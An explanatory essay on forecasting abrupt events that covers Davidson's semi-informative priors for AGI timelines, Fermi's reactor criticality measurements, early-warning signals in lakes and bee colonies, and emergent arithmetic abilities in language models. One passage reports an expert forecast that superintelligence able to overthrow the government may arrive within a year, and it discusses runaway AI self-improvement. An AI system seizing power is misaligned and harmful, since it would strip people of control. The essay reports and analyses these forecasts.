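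The same flaw affects a popular rule of thumb, that something which has lasted for some time will probably last about as long again. Davidson gives the example of a month-old building, which the rule predicts will be knocked down in about another month. This prediction doesn't account for what we know about buildings. Laplace's rule also gives different answers for the same decade depending on the length of each trial. The chance of AGI in the first ten years is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with monthly trials.

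### Four inputs instead of none

Davidson's alternative keeps the unknown coin but lets the forecaster choose four inputs. The first-trial probability, f, is the chance of success on the first trial, and roughly measures how hard AGI looked before anyone tried. The number of virtual successes, v, determines how stubbornly the estimate resists later failures. The other two inputs are the date from which to start counting and the definition of a trial. After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is

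v / (v/f + n)

Laplace's rule is the case where f = 1/2 and v = 1. Davidson's central choice for calendar years is f = 1/300 and v = 1. After 64 failures, the chance for the next year is 1/(300 + 64) = 1/364, down from 1/300 in the first year.

When v is 1, the chance of at least one success in the next m trials also has a short form, m/(1/f − 1 + n + m). For the 16 years to 2036 this gives 16/(299 + 64 + 16), or 4.2%. The formula makes it easy to see how much of any forecast comes from the wait and how much from the starting point:

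| First-trial probability | AGI within 16 years, judged in 1956 | Chance of 64 years without AGI | AGI within 16 years, judged after those 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 94% | 1.5% | 20% |
| 1/50 | 25% | 43% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 61% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 82% | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 1.6% | 94% | 1.5% |

If f is 1/300, 64 years of failure were the likely outcome, so they lower the chance of general AI within 16 years only from 5.1% to 4.2%.

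Nearly everything depends on f, which Davidson estimated from several reference classes. Eleven ambitious technologies that scientific fields had set out to build took a median of 75 years, but that list contains only successes. Cautiously assuming that such a field has a 25% chance of reaching its goal in its first century gives 1/300, and a more optimistic assumption gives 1/50. Inventions that transformed work and society have been so rare that f should be below about 1/130. AI Impacts found that a notable unsolved conjecture in mathematics had roughly a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in any given year. Davidson considers all of these arguments fairly weak and accepts any value from 1/1000 to 1/100. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a guide to the report, points out that choosing different reference classes would change the conclusions a great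 deal.

The choice of v matters less, within reason. Suppose f is 1/100 and a hundred years pass without success. The yearly chance then drops to 1/200 if v is 1, to 1/110 if v is 10, and to 1/1100 if v is 0.1. As v grows without limit, the estimate stops changing in response to failures, which would make sense only for someone who already knew the true yearly chance. Davidson prefers values between 0.5 and 1. At f = 1/300, raising v from 0.5 to 1 raises the figure for 2036 from 3.6% to 4.2%.

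### When the wait began

The start date sets the length of the observation window. Davidson chose 1956 because we learn little from the failure to build AGI before anyone was seriously trying. But people have always wanted to automate their work, so one could start the clock in 5000 BC. With f at 1/300, that would cut the chance of AGI by 2036 to 0.22%.

Such a long record carries so much weight only because it counts a year in the Bronze Age the same as a year today. If each year is weighted by its technological or economic progress, the seven thousand years before 1956 count as only about 140 to 220 modern years, and the estimate rises back to around 3%. Starting the count later also raises the estimate, though modestly. Some people would start around 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable. That raises the estimate from 4.2% to 4.8% if f is 1/300, and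 from 8.9% to 12% if f is 1/100. Excluding the early failures therefore makes more difference when the initial assumption is more optimistic.

### Years, researchers and compute

A year of AI research now involves far more people and computers than a year did in 1956, so Davidson also tried two other definitions of a trial. One was a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far, and the other was a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute anyone has used to develop a single AI system.

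| One trial is | AGI by 2036: low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more compute | 2% | 15% | 25% |

For researcher-years, Davidson set f so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research, would get the same forecast as with calendar years. AI was growing at about 11% a year, so each year counts as roughly two and a half times as many trials. This multiplies the past failures as well as the future attempts, but the forecast still rises because, with f at 1/300, the past failures had lowered it only slightly.

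In the compute count, each 1% increase in compute is one trial. Between 1956 and 2020 the price of a calculation fell by 11 factors of ten. Higher spending adds nearly seven more, because Davidson starts with one dollar's worth of compute in 1956 and ends with the roughly $4.6 million it cost to train the language model GPT-3. Each factor of ten contains about 231 successive 1% increases, so those 64 years hold about 4,100 failed trials. The 16 years to 2036 would add between 770 and 1,470, depending on whether the largest training run by then costs $100 million or $100 billion. Growth was fastest in the last decade of the record, but in this version of the count most of the trials came earlier.

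Most of the trials fall in recent years only if the count also starts late. One variant starts it when a developer first used 10^21 operations on a single system, so the earlier decades of failure aren't counted. That is Davidson's rough figure for running a brain's worth of computation for two weeks, which is about the least that anyone would need to debug an AGI. GPT-3 used 3 × 10^23, so only about 570 trials had taken place by 2020, and more than that would take place in the next 16 years. Davidson's two compute estimates that count from 1956 came to 11% and 12%, the two with a late start came to 18% and 22%, and the central estimate of 15% is roughly the average of all four.

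This means we learn less about compute from the 15% than it appears. A good part of the increase comes from judging that most of the years since 1956 did not test whether AGI could be built. Someone who thinks AGI was impossible on the computers of 1980 will find that judgement natural, and then has to accept that the failures of 1980 are no evidence about 2030.

Davidson weighted the three units equally, gave a small weight to late starts and assigned a 10% chance to AGI being impossible. This produced an overall estimate of an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a reasonable range of 1% to 18%.

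### Is failure so far a reason to expect a long wait?

Davidson concludes that the failure to build AGI so far cannot by itself justify putting the probability of AGI by 2036 much below 5%. The table of first-trial probabilities supports this. Someone who gave 1.5% in 2021 would have given 1.6% in 1956 for a period of the same length, so almost none of that person's scepticism comes from the decades in between.

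The wait does put a ceiling on the probability of AGI. With v at 1, the formula's probability for the next m trials can never exceed m/(n + m), the share of all trials, past and future, that still lie ahead. For 64 past years and 16 future ones, the ceiling is 20%, however easy AGI looked in 1956. If trials are counted by compute with a late start, the ceiling is between 57% and 72%, which rules out hardly any forecasts. The absence of warning signs therefore counts for a lot only when the observation period is long compared with the forecast period, with both measured in trials rather than years.

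The conclusion holds up against two obvious objections. The first is that AGI may be impossible, just as the letter may never have been in the desk. If the chance of that was 20% in 1956 and f is 1/300, it rises to 23% after 64 failures. Allowing for this lowers the estimated probability of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 3.2%. The second objection is that nobody knows the right value of f. If 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000 were equally plausible at the start, the failures cut the weight on 1/10 from a third to 7%, which lowers the combined estimate for 2036 from 9.5% to 5.4%. The failures lower the estimate substantially in this case, but they do so by making the most optimistic value of f less plausible, as in the coin example.

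A third challenge is more serious. Suppose AGI needs several separate parts, and we know that some of them are still missing. Even with Laplace's generous f of 1/2 for each part, two missing parts reduce the chance of AGI by 2036 from 20% to 4%, and three reduce it to 0.8%. This calculation assumes that the parts are independent, which Davidson calls an aggressive assumption. It means that even if researchers had solved 997 parts out of a thousand, those successes would not change the estimated chance of solving the last three. Still, the example shows that a forecaster can learn far more from the same 64 years by tracking which parts are missing than by recording only that AGI as a whole is absent.

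The absence of precursors can count for even more. We can rule out a large city on Mars next year because we would already see the preparations. In such cases, Davidson suggests using the framework to forecast when the precursors will appear rather than the event itself. The report similarly allows that if the AI systems of 2020 were clearly too weak for AGI to arrive by 2025, one can count those five years as failures in advance. The overall probability of AGI by 2036 then drops from 8.0% to 4.6%. That is a bigger cut than 64 years of failure made to the 1/300 forecast, though much of it comes from leaving only 11 years for AGI to arrive.

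### Edison's filaments

Many readers objected to the assumption of a constant chance. One academic reviewer had serious concerns about how the report handles change over time. The reviewer argued that if AGI needs three breakthroughs, the inputs should be recalculated after each one, and that a government hostile to AI research could suddenly alter the chance. A commenter on the forum version of Epoch AI's guide, *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, called the model worthless. The commenter argued that the earliest attempts at any particular invention have practically no chance, but that success soon becomes almost inevitable once the prerequisites exist.

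In the argument that followed, a defender of the model pointed out that Thomas Edison searched for a light bulb filament by trial and error, testing thousands of materials. If he had tried carbonised cotton first, he would have succeeded on the first attempt. The critic replied that thousands of ancient Greeks could have worked for centuries without making an electric light. Inventors were building crude electric lamps by the early 19th century, and someone patented an incandescent bulb about 40 years before Edison did.

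Both are right about different periods. It is reasonable to assume a constant chance of inventing the light bulb in Edison's laboratory, once glass, vacuum pumps and electricity were all available, but not in the two thousand years before. It is hard for a forecaster to know which kind of period AI is in.

Davidson has three replies. First, one can start counting years of research later, leaving out the early years when there was no hope of success. Second, one can model AGI as a series of steps, each of unknown difficulty, so that the yearly chance of success starts near zero and climbs. If this model and the original give the same chance of success over the first hundred years, they agree to within a factor of two after about 50 years of research, because a forecaster who doesn't know how many steps are left must allow for there being only one. Third, the coin isn't needed, because one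 can spread probability directly over the total effort required. Any reasonable spread that starts from the same views about difficulty should give a similar answer for 2036.

These replies work for someone who knows as little as the framework requires. Davidson asks what someone should believe if they went into isolation in 1956 and afterwards learned only the size of the field and that AGI had not arrived. That person has no reason to single out the 2020s. Someone who has watched the field may have one, and if so, past failures count for little, as they did for the successive models whose hazard kept doubling. If the number of trials doubled every eight years, the ceiling on the forecast would rise from 20% to 75%.

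### The forecast in late 2026

Davidson made his forecast in March 2021 and deliberately ignored what AI systems could do. Six more years have passed without AGI. On the calendar-year count with f at 1/300, the chance of AGI is now 2.6% by 2036 and only about 0.5% for 2027 and 2028 together.

Hardly anyone in the current debate is near those numbers. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published that November, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. Much of the reason for the change was AI's progress in mathematics, from barely managing high-school competition problems in 2024 to solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in 2026. Patel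 thinks AI research rewards persistence and wide knowledge as mathematics does, and depends less on theory.

Two weeks later, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind was the sceptic in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, a rapid feedback loop of AI improving AI, will produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. The other guest, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, puts the chance of such an explosion above 50%. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano gives a 1 in 3 chance that within a year, if nobody slows down, there will be superintelligence able to overthrow the government.

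These events differ slightly from Davidson's AGI, and most are more demanding. Even so, Erdil's 20% is nearly forty times the probability that the calendar-year count gives for the same two years. Someone who started from that count would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 46 to reach 20%, and about 90 to think Patel's forecast more likely than not. That is a lot for one observation, but two signs that were each ten times as probable if AGI was near would be enough, provided the second was still ten times as probable after taking the first into account. Someone who started from the compute count would need weaker evidence.

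People still cite the absence of warning signs as evidence against sudden AI capabilities. One reader told Patel that they use AI at work all day and see nothing like what the essay describes. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel agrees that present models lack some basic learning abilities and that this limits their use in ordinary jobs. But the essay predicts that AI research will be automated first. Most offices would look much the same this year whether or not that is about to happen, so the reader's experience is better evidence about office work than about the forecast.

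Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about what happens once AI does the research. With a fixed stock of computers, better AI might find ways to use them more efficiently, which would in turn produce better AI. This loop might raise efficiency by many factors of ten or stop early. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to be confident that it would run for long. Seventy years of human research without AGI can't settle this, because AI has never done all of the research. Anyone who thinks automated research changes the odds therefore has very few relevant failures to count.

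## Sudden thresholds in physics and ecology

A tally of failures, like the seventy years without AGI, shows only whether an event has happened. In some systems, people can also measure how close an abrupt event is. The first nuclear reactor is the clearest example. Lakes, animal populations and bee colonies can also change abruptly, but ecologists have spent about twenty years looking for an equally good measure of how close these changes are, with much less success.

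### The Chicago reactor

In autumn 1942, the physicist Enrico Fermi's team stacked layers of graphite bricks and uranium lumps into a pile in a squash court at the University of Chicago. Reed (2020) explains the physics in *Piles of piles*, a history of such wartime piles. A neutron that hits a uranium nucleus can split it, releasing two or three new neutrons. Some of these split further nuclei, while others escape from the pile or end up in atoms that do not split. A bigger pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons through the surface.

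*Applications of Nuclear Physics* (2017) defines the multiplication factor, k, as the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. Uranium gives off a few neutrons by itself, without any outside source. If k is below 1, each of these starts a family that dies out. One neutron leads on average to k more, then to k², and so on, so the size of the whole family is

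1 + k + k² + k³ + ... = 1/(1 − k)

The total is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. When k reaches 1, the total has no limit and the reaction sustains itself. The change is abrupt because the neutron level settles down just below the threshold but keeps growing just above it. However, the total climbs well before the threshold, and its inverse, 1 − k, falls to zero exactly there. Anyone who plots the inverse of the neutron count as the pile grows can extend the line to see where it will reach zero.

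Every night the team left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the pile, where neutrons made it radioactive, and measured its activity the next morning. Fermi (1952) explains in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* that this activity grows with the square of the pile's radius even in a material that could only just sustain a reaction in an infinitely large pile. Fermi therefore divided the squared radius by the activity. The result stays constant in such a material as the pile grows, but in a better one it falls to zero at the critical size.

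| Layers built | Foil count per minute | Squared radius / count | Layer at which a straight line reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 | |
| 25 | 148 | 270 | 47.5 |
| 33 | 345 | 178 | 48.5 |
| 41 | 850 | 98 | 50.8 |
| 47 | 1,940 | 52 | 53.8 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 | 54.7 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 | 55.8 |

The forecasts in the last column come from extending a straight line through each of Fermi's readings and the one above it. The count rose almost 300-fold between layers 15 and 54, whereas growth in size alone would have raised it about sevenfold. All the straight-line forecasts put the threshold too early, which is the safe direction, and they improved as the pile approached it. Fermi's own curve reached zero at about layer 56, and the team stopped after layer 57. On 2 December they pulled out the cadmium strips that had been absorbing neutrons. With all the strips out, k was about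 1.0006 and the intensity doubled roughly every minute.

Counting failures would have been useless here. After 55 layers without a self-sustaining reaction, Laplace's rule gives the next layer a 1 in 57 chance of producing one.

The team's advance estimates were not very accurate either. According to the United States Government's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the pile reached its critical size at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates called for. Builders who relied on those estimates and took no readings would have gone well past the threshold. The team used theory mainly to work out what to measure and what value it would have at the critical point, and based the forecast itself on the measurements.

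Such readings are much less precise far from the threshold. In *Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems*, Hutchinson, Alwin and colleagues (2021) reanalyzed wartime experiments at Los Alamos, where physicists measured spheres of enriched uranium as the metal arrived in batches. The first sphere weighed 525 grams and the largest about 14 or 15 kilograms. Hutchinson and colleagues used the old readings to estimate the critical mass of pure uranium-235, for which the modern figure is about 46 kilograms. The estimates from small spheres varied widely, while those from larger ones were closer to each other and to the modern figure. The formula predicts this, because raising k from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the neutron count by only an eighth, which is easy to lose in measurement error, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the count.

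### Slow recovery as a warning sign

A second sign Fermi noticed was that the neutron level took longer to settle after a change as the pile got closer to the critical point. With one of the control strips a centimetre from its critical position, settling took about four hours, and the settling time was inversely proportional to that distance.

Ecologists look for the same effect in living systems and call it critical slowing down. A shallow lake can stay clear for years while fertiliser washes into it, then quickly turn murky and stay murky even if the pollution falls somewhat. Ecologists hope that before the lake changes, it will recover more and more slowly from small disturbances, such as a storm or a warm week.

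The simplest noisy system shows what to look for. Let x be the distance of a population from its usual level. Recovery shrinks x at a rate r, while random disturbances of strength s keep pushing it up or down. The disturbances add s² to the variance of x per unit of time, and recovery removes 2r times the variance. The two balance when

variance = s²/(2r)

The autocorrelation, meaning the correlation between x now and x after a gap of dt, is

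autocorrelation = exp(−r·dt)

As r falls towards zero, the variance grows without limit and the autocorrelation approaches 1. The population wanders further from its usual level, and each observation looks more like the one before.

*Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2026) applies these formulas to the standard model of a tipping point, in which a stable state meets an unstable one and both disappear. In that model, r is proportional to the square root of the distance to the threshold. The warning sign is therefore weaker than in the reactor, where the count is inversely proportional to the distance itself. The table starts both systems at the same relative point and sets r to 1 there.

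| Share of the way to the threshold | Recovery rate r | Variance | Autocorrelation after one unit of time | Neutron count in a reactor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1× | 0.37 | 1× |
| 50% | 0.71 | 1.4× | 0.49 | 2× |
| 75% | 0.5 | 2× | 0.61 | 4× |
| 99% | 0.1 | 10× | 0.90 | 100× |

A lake that has moved halfway to its threshold shows a 40% rise in variance, which takes a lot of data to detect. An estimate of variance from 50 independent observations is typically off by about 20%. Recovery slows as the lake approaches the threshold, which makes successive observations less independent and the estimate less accurate. The strength of the disturbances, s, may also change, and a run of stormy years would raise the variance even if the lake were far from a threshold.

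Ecologists may also be measuring the wrong thing. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen study an observer whose measurements mix the variable that is losing stability with others that are not. Suppose, for illustration, that the variable losing stability contributes only a tenth of the measured variance at the start, and that the observer raises an alarm when the total has risen by half. Its variance must then grow sixfold, which happens 97% of the way to the threshold. If it had contributed all the variance, the alarm would have come at 56%. The sign always appears eventually in this model, but it can come too late to be useful. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, found that in fairly simple ecological models the most common warning signs can fail to appear at all before a collapse. They add that researchers need detailed knowledge of the approaching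 threshold to tell whether signs will precede it, and often get that knowledge only after the collapse.

### Tipping without a weakening state

All of this applies to systems whose usual state is gradually disappearing. Chekroun and Lucarini (2026), in *Ruelle-Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems*, sort abrupt changes by cause, and the disappearance of the usual state is only one of several. In noise-induced tipping, the usual state remains just as stable, but an unusually large random fluctuation carries the system out of it. In rate-induced tipping, conditions change too fast for the system to keep up, although it could have adapted to the same change if it had happened more slowly. A single outside shock can also cause an abrupt change, such as a sudden increase in fishing that pushes a fish population below the size at which it can replace itself.

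Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues note in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) that theory links critical slowing down to most changes in which an equilibrium vanishes or becomes unstable, but not to chance escapes, rate-induced tipping or shocks. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) adds that a system may have a threshold of the kind linked to critical slowing down but approach it too quickly or unevenly for anyone to detect a gradual trend beforehand.

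For these types of change, a null result has a likelihood ratio close to 1, however good the instruments are. Sampling more often would not change that, just as casting Sober's net more often would not catch small fish. Steady variance in a lake is therefore reassuring only if there is reason to think that the lake, if it changes, will change because its usual state has weakened.

Warning signs can also appear with no threshold nearby. Chekroun and Lucarini simulated a system in which every underlying recovery rate stayed fixed but disturbances could grow for a while before dying away. Its variance rose about a thousandfold and its autocorrelation reached 0.9997, which are stronger warning signs than a real approach to a threshold would produce. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show warning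 signs and never tip.

### Studying only the systems that collapsed

Testing a warning sign by checking whether it came before past collapses can be misleading. The ecologists Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings showed why in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012). They simulated populations that die out if they fall below a certain size. They held all conditions constant, so no population was becoming less stable and any collapse was due to chance. In 266 runs the population collapsed. They then measured the trends in variance and autocorrelation over the 500 observations before each collapse, as a researcher with historical data would.

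Both trends were upward more often than in the simulations as a whole. A population that collapses by chance must move in the same direction many times in a row, because recovery would otherwise pull it back. Such a run makes successive observations look alike and takes the population unusually far from its normal level, so both measures rise. A researcher with only those 266 records might conclude that the warning signs had worked, although nothing had deteriorated. Boettiger and Hastings also fitted a mathematical model of a weakening equilibrium to each record, and this method gave no false signs in any of the 266.

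Another ecologist suggested using the rising trends to forecast chance collapses. Boettiger and Hastings (2013) replied in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* with a system that has only one stable state, so it cannot tip into another. They ran it many times, picked out the runs with an unusually large excursion, and found the same rising trends. The trends therefore indicate that an excursion is under way, but most excursions end in recovery.

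Chance escapes are especially hard to anticipate. If the edge is a distance L away and the noise has strength σ, the typical wait for an escape grows in proportion to exp(L²/σ²), while the duration of the escape itself grows only as log(L/σ). Moving the edge from 3σ to 4σ away makes the wait about 1,100 times longer but the escape only about a quarter longer. Observers would see a very long quiet period and then a very short warning interval, and they could not use the length of the quiet period to predict when the warning interval will start.

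The prosecutor's fallacy gets its name from a criminal case. In 1968 the Supreme Court of California reversed a conviction in which the prosecution had relied on a calculation that fewer than 1 in 12 million people would match a description of the culprit. That figure was the chance that a random innocent person would match. The jury needed the chance that a matching person was innocent, which also depends on how many other people might match. Similarly, the chance of a warning sign before a collapse differs from the chance of a collapse after a warning sign. If 10% of lakes are about to collapse, and an alarm goes off for 60% of those and 40% of the others, then a lake with an alarm has only a 14% chance of being about to collapse.

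Studies of past collapses supply the 60% rate of warnings before collapse but not the 40% rate of false alarms, which requires records of systems that did not collapse. This gap matters as much for null results as for alarms, because the likelihood ratio of a null result also depends on both rates. With the figures above, that ratio is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, so finding no warning signs in a lake lowers its chance of changing from 10% to about 7%.

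### Lakes that changed and lakes that did not

Experiments avoid the bias because researchers choose the systems before anyone knows what will happen. The review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* describes the best-known experiment. The ecologist Stephen Carpenter and colleagues gradually added fish-eating fish to a Wisconsin lake until its food web reorganised, and variance and autocorrelation rose as the change approached. Critical slowing down can therefore occur in a real lake, but it is much less certain that ordinary monitoring data would reveal it.

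In *Evaluating early-warning indicators of critical transitions in natural aquatic ecosystems*, Gsell, Scharfenberger and colleagues examined five well-studied freshwater systems that had gone through sudden, lasting changes. They applied four indicators to 16 records from the years before the changes, and the indicator failed in 44% of the 64 cases. At least one indicator moved in the expected direction in 14 of the 16 records, which is no better than chance, since four coin tosses produce at least one head 15 times out of 16. Autocorrelation rose in ten records and the standard deviation in nine. Both rose in five, about as many as one would expect if the two were unrelated. Gsell and colleagues point out that they had no comparable lakes without a change, so their detection rate of 56% cannot by itself show how much weight a missing sign should carry.

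O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, filled that gap. They collected long records of plankton from nine lakes in several parts of the world. To classify the changes in each lake, they looked for sudden breaks over time, breaks in the response to temperature and nutrients, and evidence of two distinct states. Only four of the 18 communities (plant and animal plankton counted separately in each lake) fitted the pattern of a vanishing equilibrium, and some well-known sudden changes did not. This classification gave 44 records that led up to such a change and 242 that did not.

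They then ran many indicators on both groups, after choosing the data treatment that most helped each method recognise the lakes that changed. Most indicators did no better than guessing. The best family of methods, which combined several species and added new data as it arrived, correctly classified 59% of monthly records and 71% of yearly ones, with wide uncertainty. No single indicator was reliable on both groups of lakes at both time scales.

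O'Brien and colleagues report success rates separately for the two groups, so we can calculate how strongly the absence of a warning would have counted against a sudden change. The table includes the indicator with the best overall record and EWSNet, a machine-learning model trained to recognise approaching tipping points. EWSNet has two versions, one trained on rescaled data and the other on data that was not rescaled.

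| Indicator | Detection probability | False-alarm rate | Weight of silence | Belief after silence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 60% | 40% | 0.67 | 40% |
| Best all-round, monthly data | 62% | 51% | 0.78 | 44% |
| Best all-round, yearly data | 70% | 48% | 0.58 | 37% |
| EWSNet unscaled, monthly data | 92% | 80% | 0.40 | 29% |
| EWSNet unscaled, yearly data | 88% | 94% | 2.0 | 67% |
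| EWSNet scaled, monthly data | 12% | 23% | 1.14 | 53% |

These are central estimates, and the true values could be quite different. Even so, someone who started at 50% would rarely have changed their estimate much. The absence of a warning was most reassuring with the unscaled EWSNet on monthly data, which gave false alarms for four in five of the lakes that weren't about to change. Because this model so rarely gives no warning, the absence of one is fairly informative. But a high detection rate doesn't guarantee this. On yearly data the same model detected 88% of the changes and gave false alarms at an even higher rate, so a lake with no warning was, if anything, more likely to be about to change.

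If each null result multiplies the odds by 0.67, five independent ones would lower a belief from 50% to 12%. But five indicators calculated from the same plankton record are not independent, because they all fail if plankton was the wrong thing to measure.

### Ten bee colonies

Proverbio and colleagues separated three claims that people often conflate when they say a system gives warning, and tested all three on honeybees. The first is that the sign exists, meaning that the system can undergo the kind of change that produces it. The second is that someone with realistic data could detect the sign. The third is that the sign predicts collapse, meaning that a colony with it is more likely to collapse than one without it.

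In three published models of a bee colony, the colony shrinks towards zero as the death rate of foraging bees rises, and critical slowing down accompanies the approach to collapse, so a warning sign should exist. But in simulations with a slowly rising death rate, the trends in variance and autocorrelation became statistically significant only with about 1,600 days of data, even when observations were frequent. A year of data gave no lasting significant trend at any sampling rate. Colonies infested with the parasitic mite *Varroa destructor* can collapse within a year or two, so a beekeeper would need to collect data for longer than the whole decline lasts.

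For the last claim, they used records from ten hives in northern Italy in 2018. Beekeepers treated five of them against the mite and left the other five infested. All the treated colonies survived, and four of the infested ones collapsed. Sensors recorded the temperature inside each hive every 20 minutes from August to November. A healthy colony keeps its hive near 35°C in summer, so temperature should give some indication of the colony's strength.

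Variance and autocorrelation often rose both in the hives that later collapsed and in those that survived. The team scored each indicator on a scale where 1 means perfect separation of collapsing and surviving colonies and 0.5 means no better than guessing. With daily averages, variance scored 0.32 and autocorrelation 0.48. With 20-minute readings, they scored 0.53 and 0.38. Average temperature, which can be used as an indicator without any theory of tipping points, scored highest, with 0.57 on the daily averages and 0.66 on the 20-minute readings.

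The team also tried a practical alarm based on a sustained fall in average temperature. With daily data, it went off in eight of the ten hives, including all six that survived. The other two hives collapsed, so a beekeeper reassured by the lack of an alarm would have been wrong both times. With 20-minute data, the alarm went off in every hive, so those data can't show what a missing alarm means. Ten hives are far too few to establish general error rates, and the team chose the alarm's threshold using the same data. The result is still a reason not to assume that a warning sign is more common before a collapse than otherwise, as Stephens's condition requires.

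Proverbio and colleagues suggest several reasons for the poor performance. Temperature follows colony strength only loosely, and in some hives it stayed steady for weeks while the number of bees fell. Death rates may have risen too fast for the theory to apply. The random fluctuations in temperature were also strongly correlated from one moment to the next, which can hide the extra correlation that slow recovery would add.

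### What an AI threshold would need

Comparisons between these systems and AI are only analogies, since nobody has shown that AI abilities in general follow either kind of mathematics. But they help identify what we would need to know before treating a failure to find warning signs as strong evidence against sudden capabilities.

An AI threshold would resemble the reactor if researchers could name a quantity that must reach a known value before the ability appears, and could measure it while it was still well short of that value. The quantity might be a precursor inside the neural network, or a rate of partial success that rises in a regular way with compute. The closest formal match is the feedback loop that Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about. If each improvement in AI led on average to k further improvements of the same size, the total gain would be 1/(1 − k) times the original one for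 k below 1. A researcher who found k at 0.5 one year and 0.8 the next would have good reason to worry, even though no runaway had occurred. But AI researchers, unlike Fermi, have no agreed way to measure k, and it could fall again as the easy improvements ran out.

A reading like that would give hardly any null results in the ordinary sense. A low value would show how far away the threshold was, as the foil did at layer 33, and people with different priors would soon have to agree about that distance.

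The threshold would resemble the lake if developers watched general test scores that rise and fall for many reasons and have no known relation to the ability. A clean record would then have a weight closer to 0.7 than to 0.1. It might have no weight if the ability depended on a shock or a chance escape, such as the invention of a new training method. A very large increase in compute from one model to the next would be like adding twenty layers to the pile without taking a reading.

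A few measurements can be enough to forecast a threshold if they are informative enough. Two of Fermi's, at layers 15 and 36, would have forecast a critical point at about layer 49, seven layers before the actual one. The hive sensors took 72 readings a day for months, yet the best indicator calculated from them did only modestly better than guessing. Developers may therefore learn more from tests that show no warning signs by finding out how scores relate to the distance from a threshold than by testing more often.

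## Arithmetic in language models and the dispute over emergent abilities

Arithmetic is one of the few AI abilities for which researchers have worked out how test scores relate to how close a model is to succeeding. Small language models failed at multi-digit sums and much larger ones succeeded, and researchers then argued for years about whether the ability had appeared abruptly. The answer depends largely on how the sums are scored, as does how much weight a score of zero deserves.

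### The jumps

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. The paper collects published results for model families whose members differ mainly in scale, measured by training compute or by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In most of these tests, the model saw a few solved examples in its prompt before answering a new question.

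One test mixed three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of compute, then their scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion. For addition and subtraction with four or five digits, GPT-3 needed 175 billion parameters.

Word in Context, a test of whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, is an example of how people misread such a record. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing. Its developers suggested that the model's design might be the cause and proposed training a different kind of model. Chinchilla, a later model trained with somewhat more compute, also failed. Then Google's PaLM, which had a similar design and about eight times the compute of GPT-3, scored well above chance. The earlier failures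 were about equally likely whether the task needed a new design or just more compute, so they were poor evidence for either explanation.

Abilities also depend on more than scale. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while LaMDA and GPT-3 models more than twice its size did not, perhaps because PaLM's training data was better. So even if no tested model below a certain size has shown an ability, another model below that size may have it.

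### How marking can create a jump

The best-known objection came a year later, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023). The paper argued that many of the jumps come from all-or-nothing marking, which gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. If a sum has a four-digit answer and the model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁴. A model that guesses digits at random has a p of 10%.

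| Chance that each digit is right | Average wrong digits per answer | Whole answer right | Chance of scoring zero on 100 sums | Chance of scoring zero on 1,000 sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6 | 0.01% | 99% | 90% |
| 20% | 3.2 | 0.16% | 85% | 20% |
| 30% | 2.8 | 0.81% | 44% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 6% | 0.2% | almost none |
| 90% | 0.4 | 66% | almost none | almost none |

As p rises from 10% to 50%, the number of wrong digits falls by almost half, but the share of correct answers reaches only 6%. Most of the increase in correct answers comes after p passes 50%.

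The number of questions also affects whether a test detects early progress. A model with a true success rate of 0.5% scores zero on a 100-question test 61% of the time, but on a 1,000-question test less than 1% of the time. A test can therefore make a slow rise look like a flat line followed by a jump if it compresses early progress into very small success rates and has too few questions to distinguish those rates from zero.

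Schaeffer and colleagues connect this to scale with a simple formula. A model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, tends to fall smoothly as the model grows. If the loss per digit falls as a power of the number of parameters N, then for some constants c and a,

chance that one digit is right = exp(−(c/N)^a)

chance that all L digits are right = exp(−L(c/N)^a)

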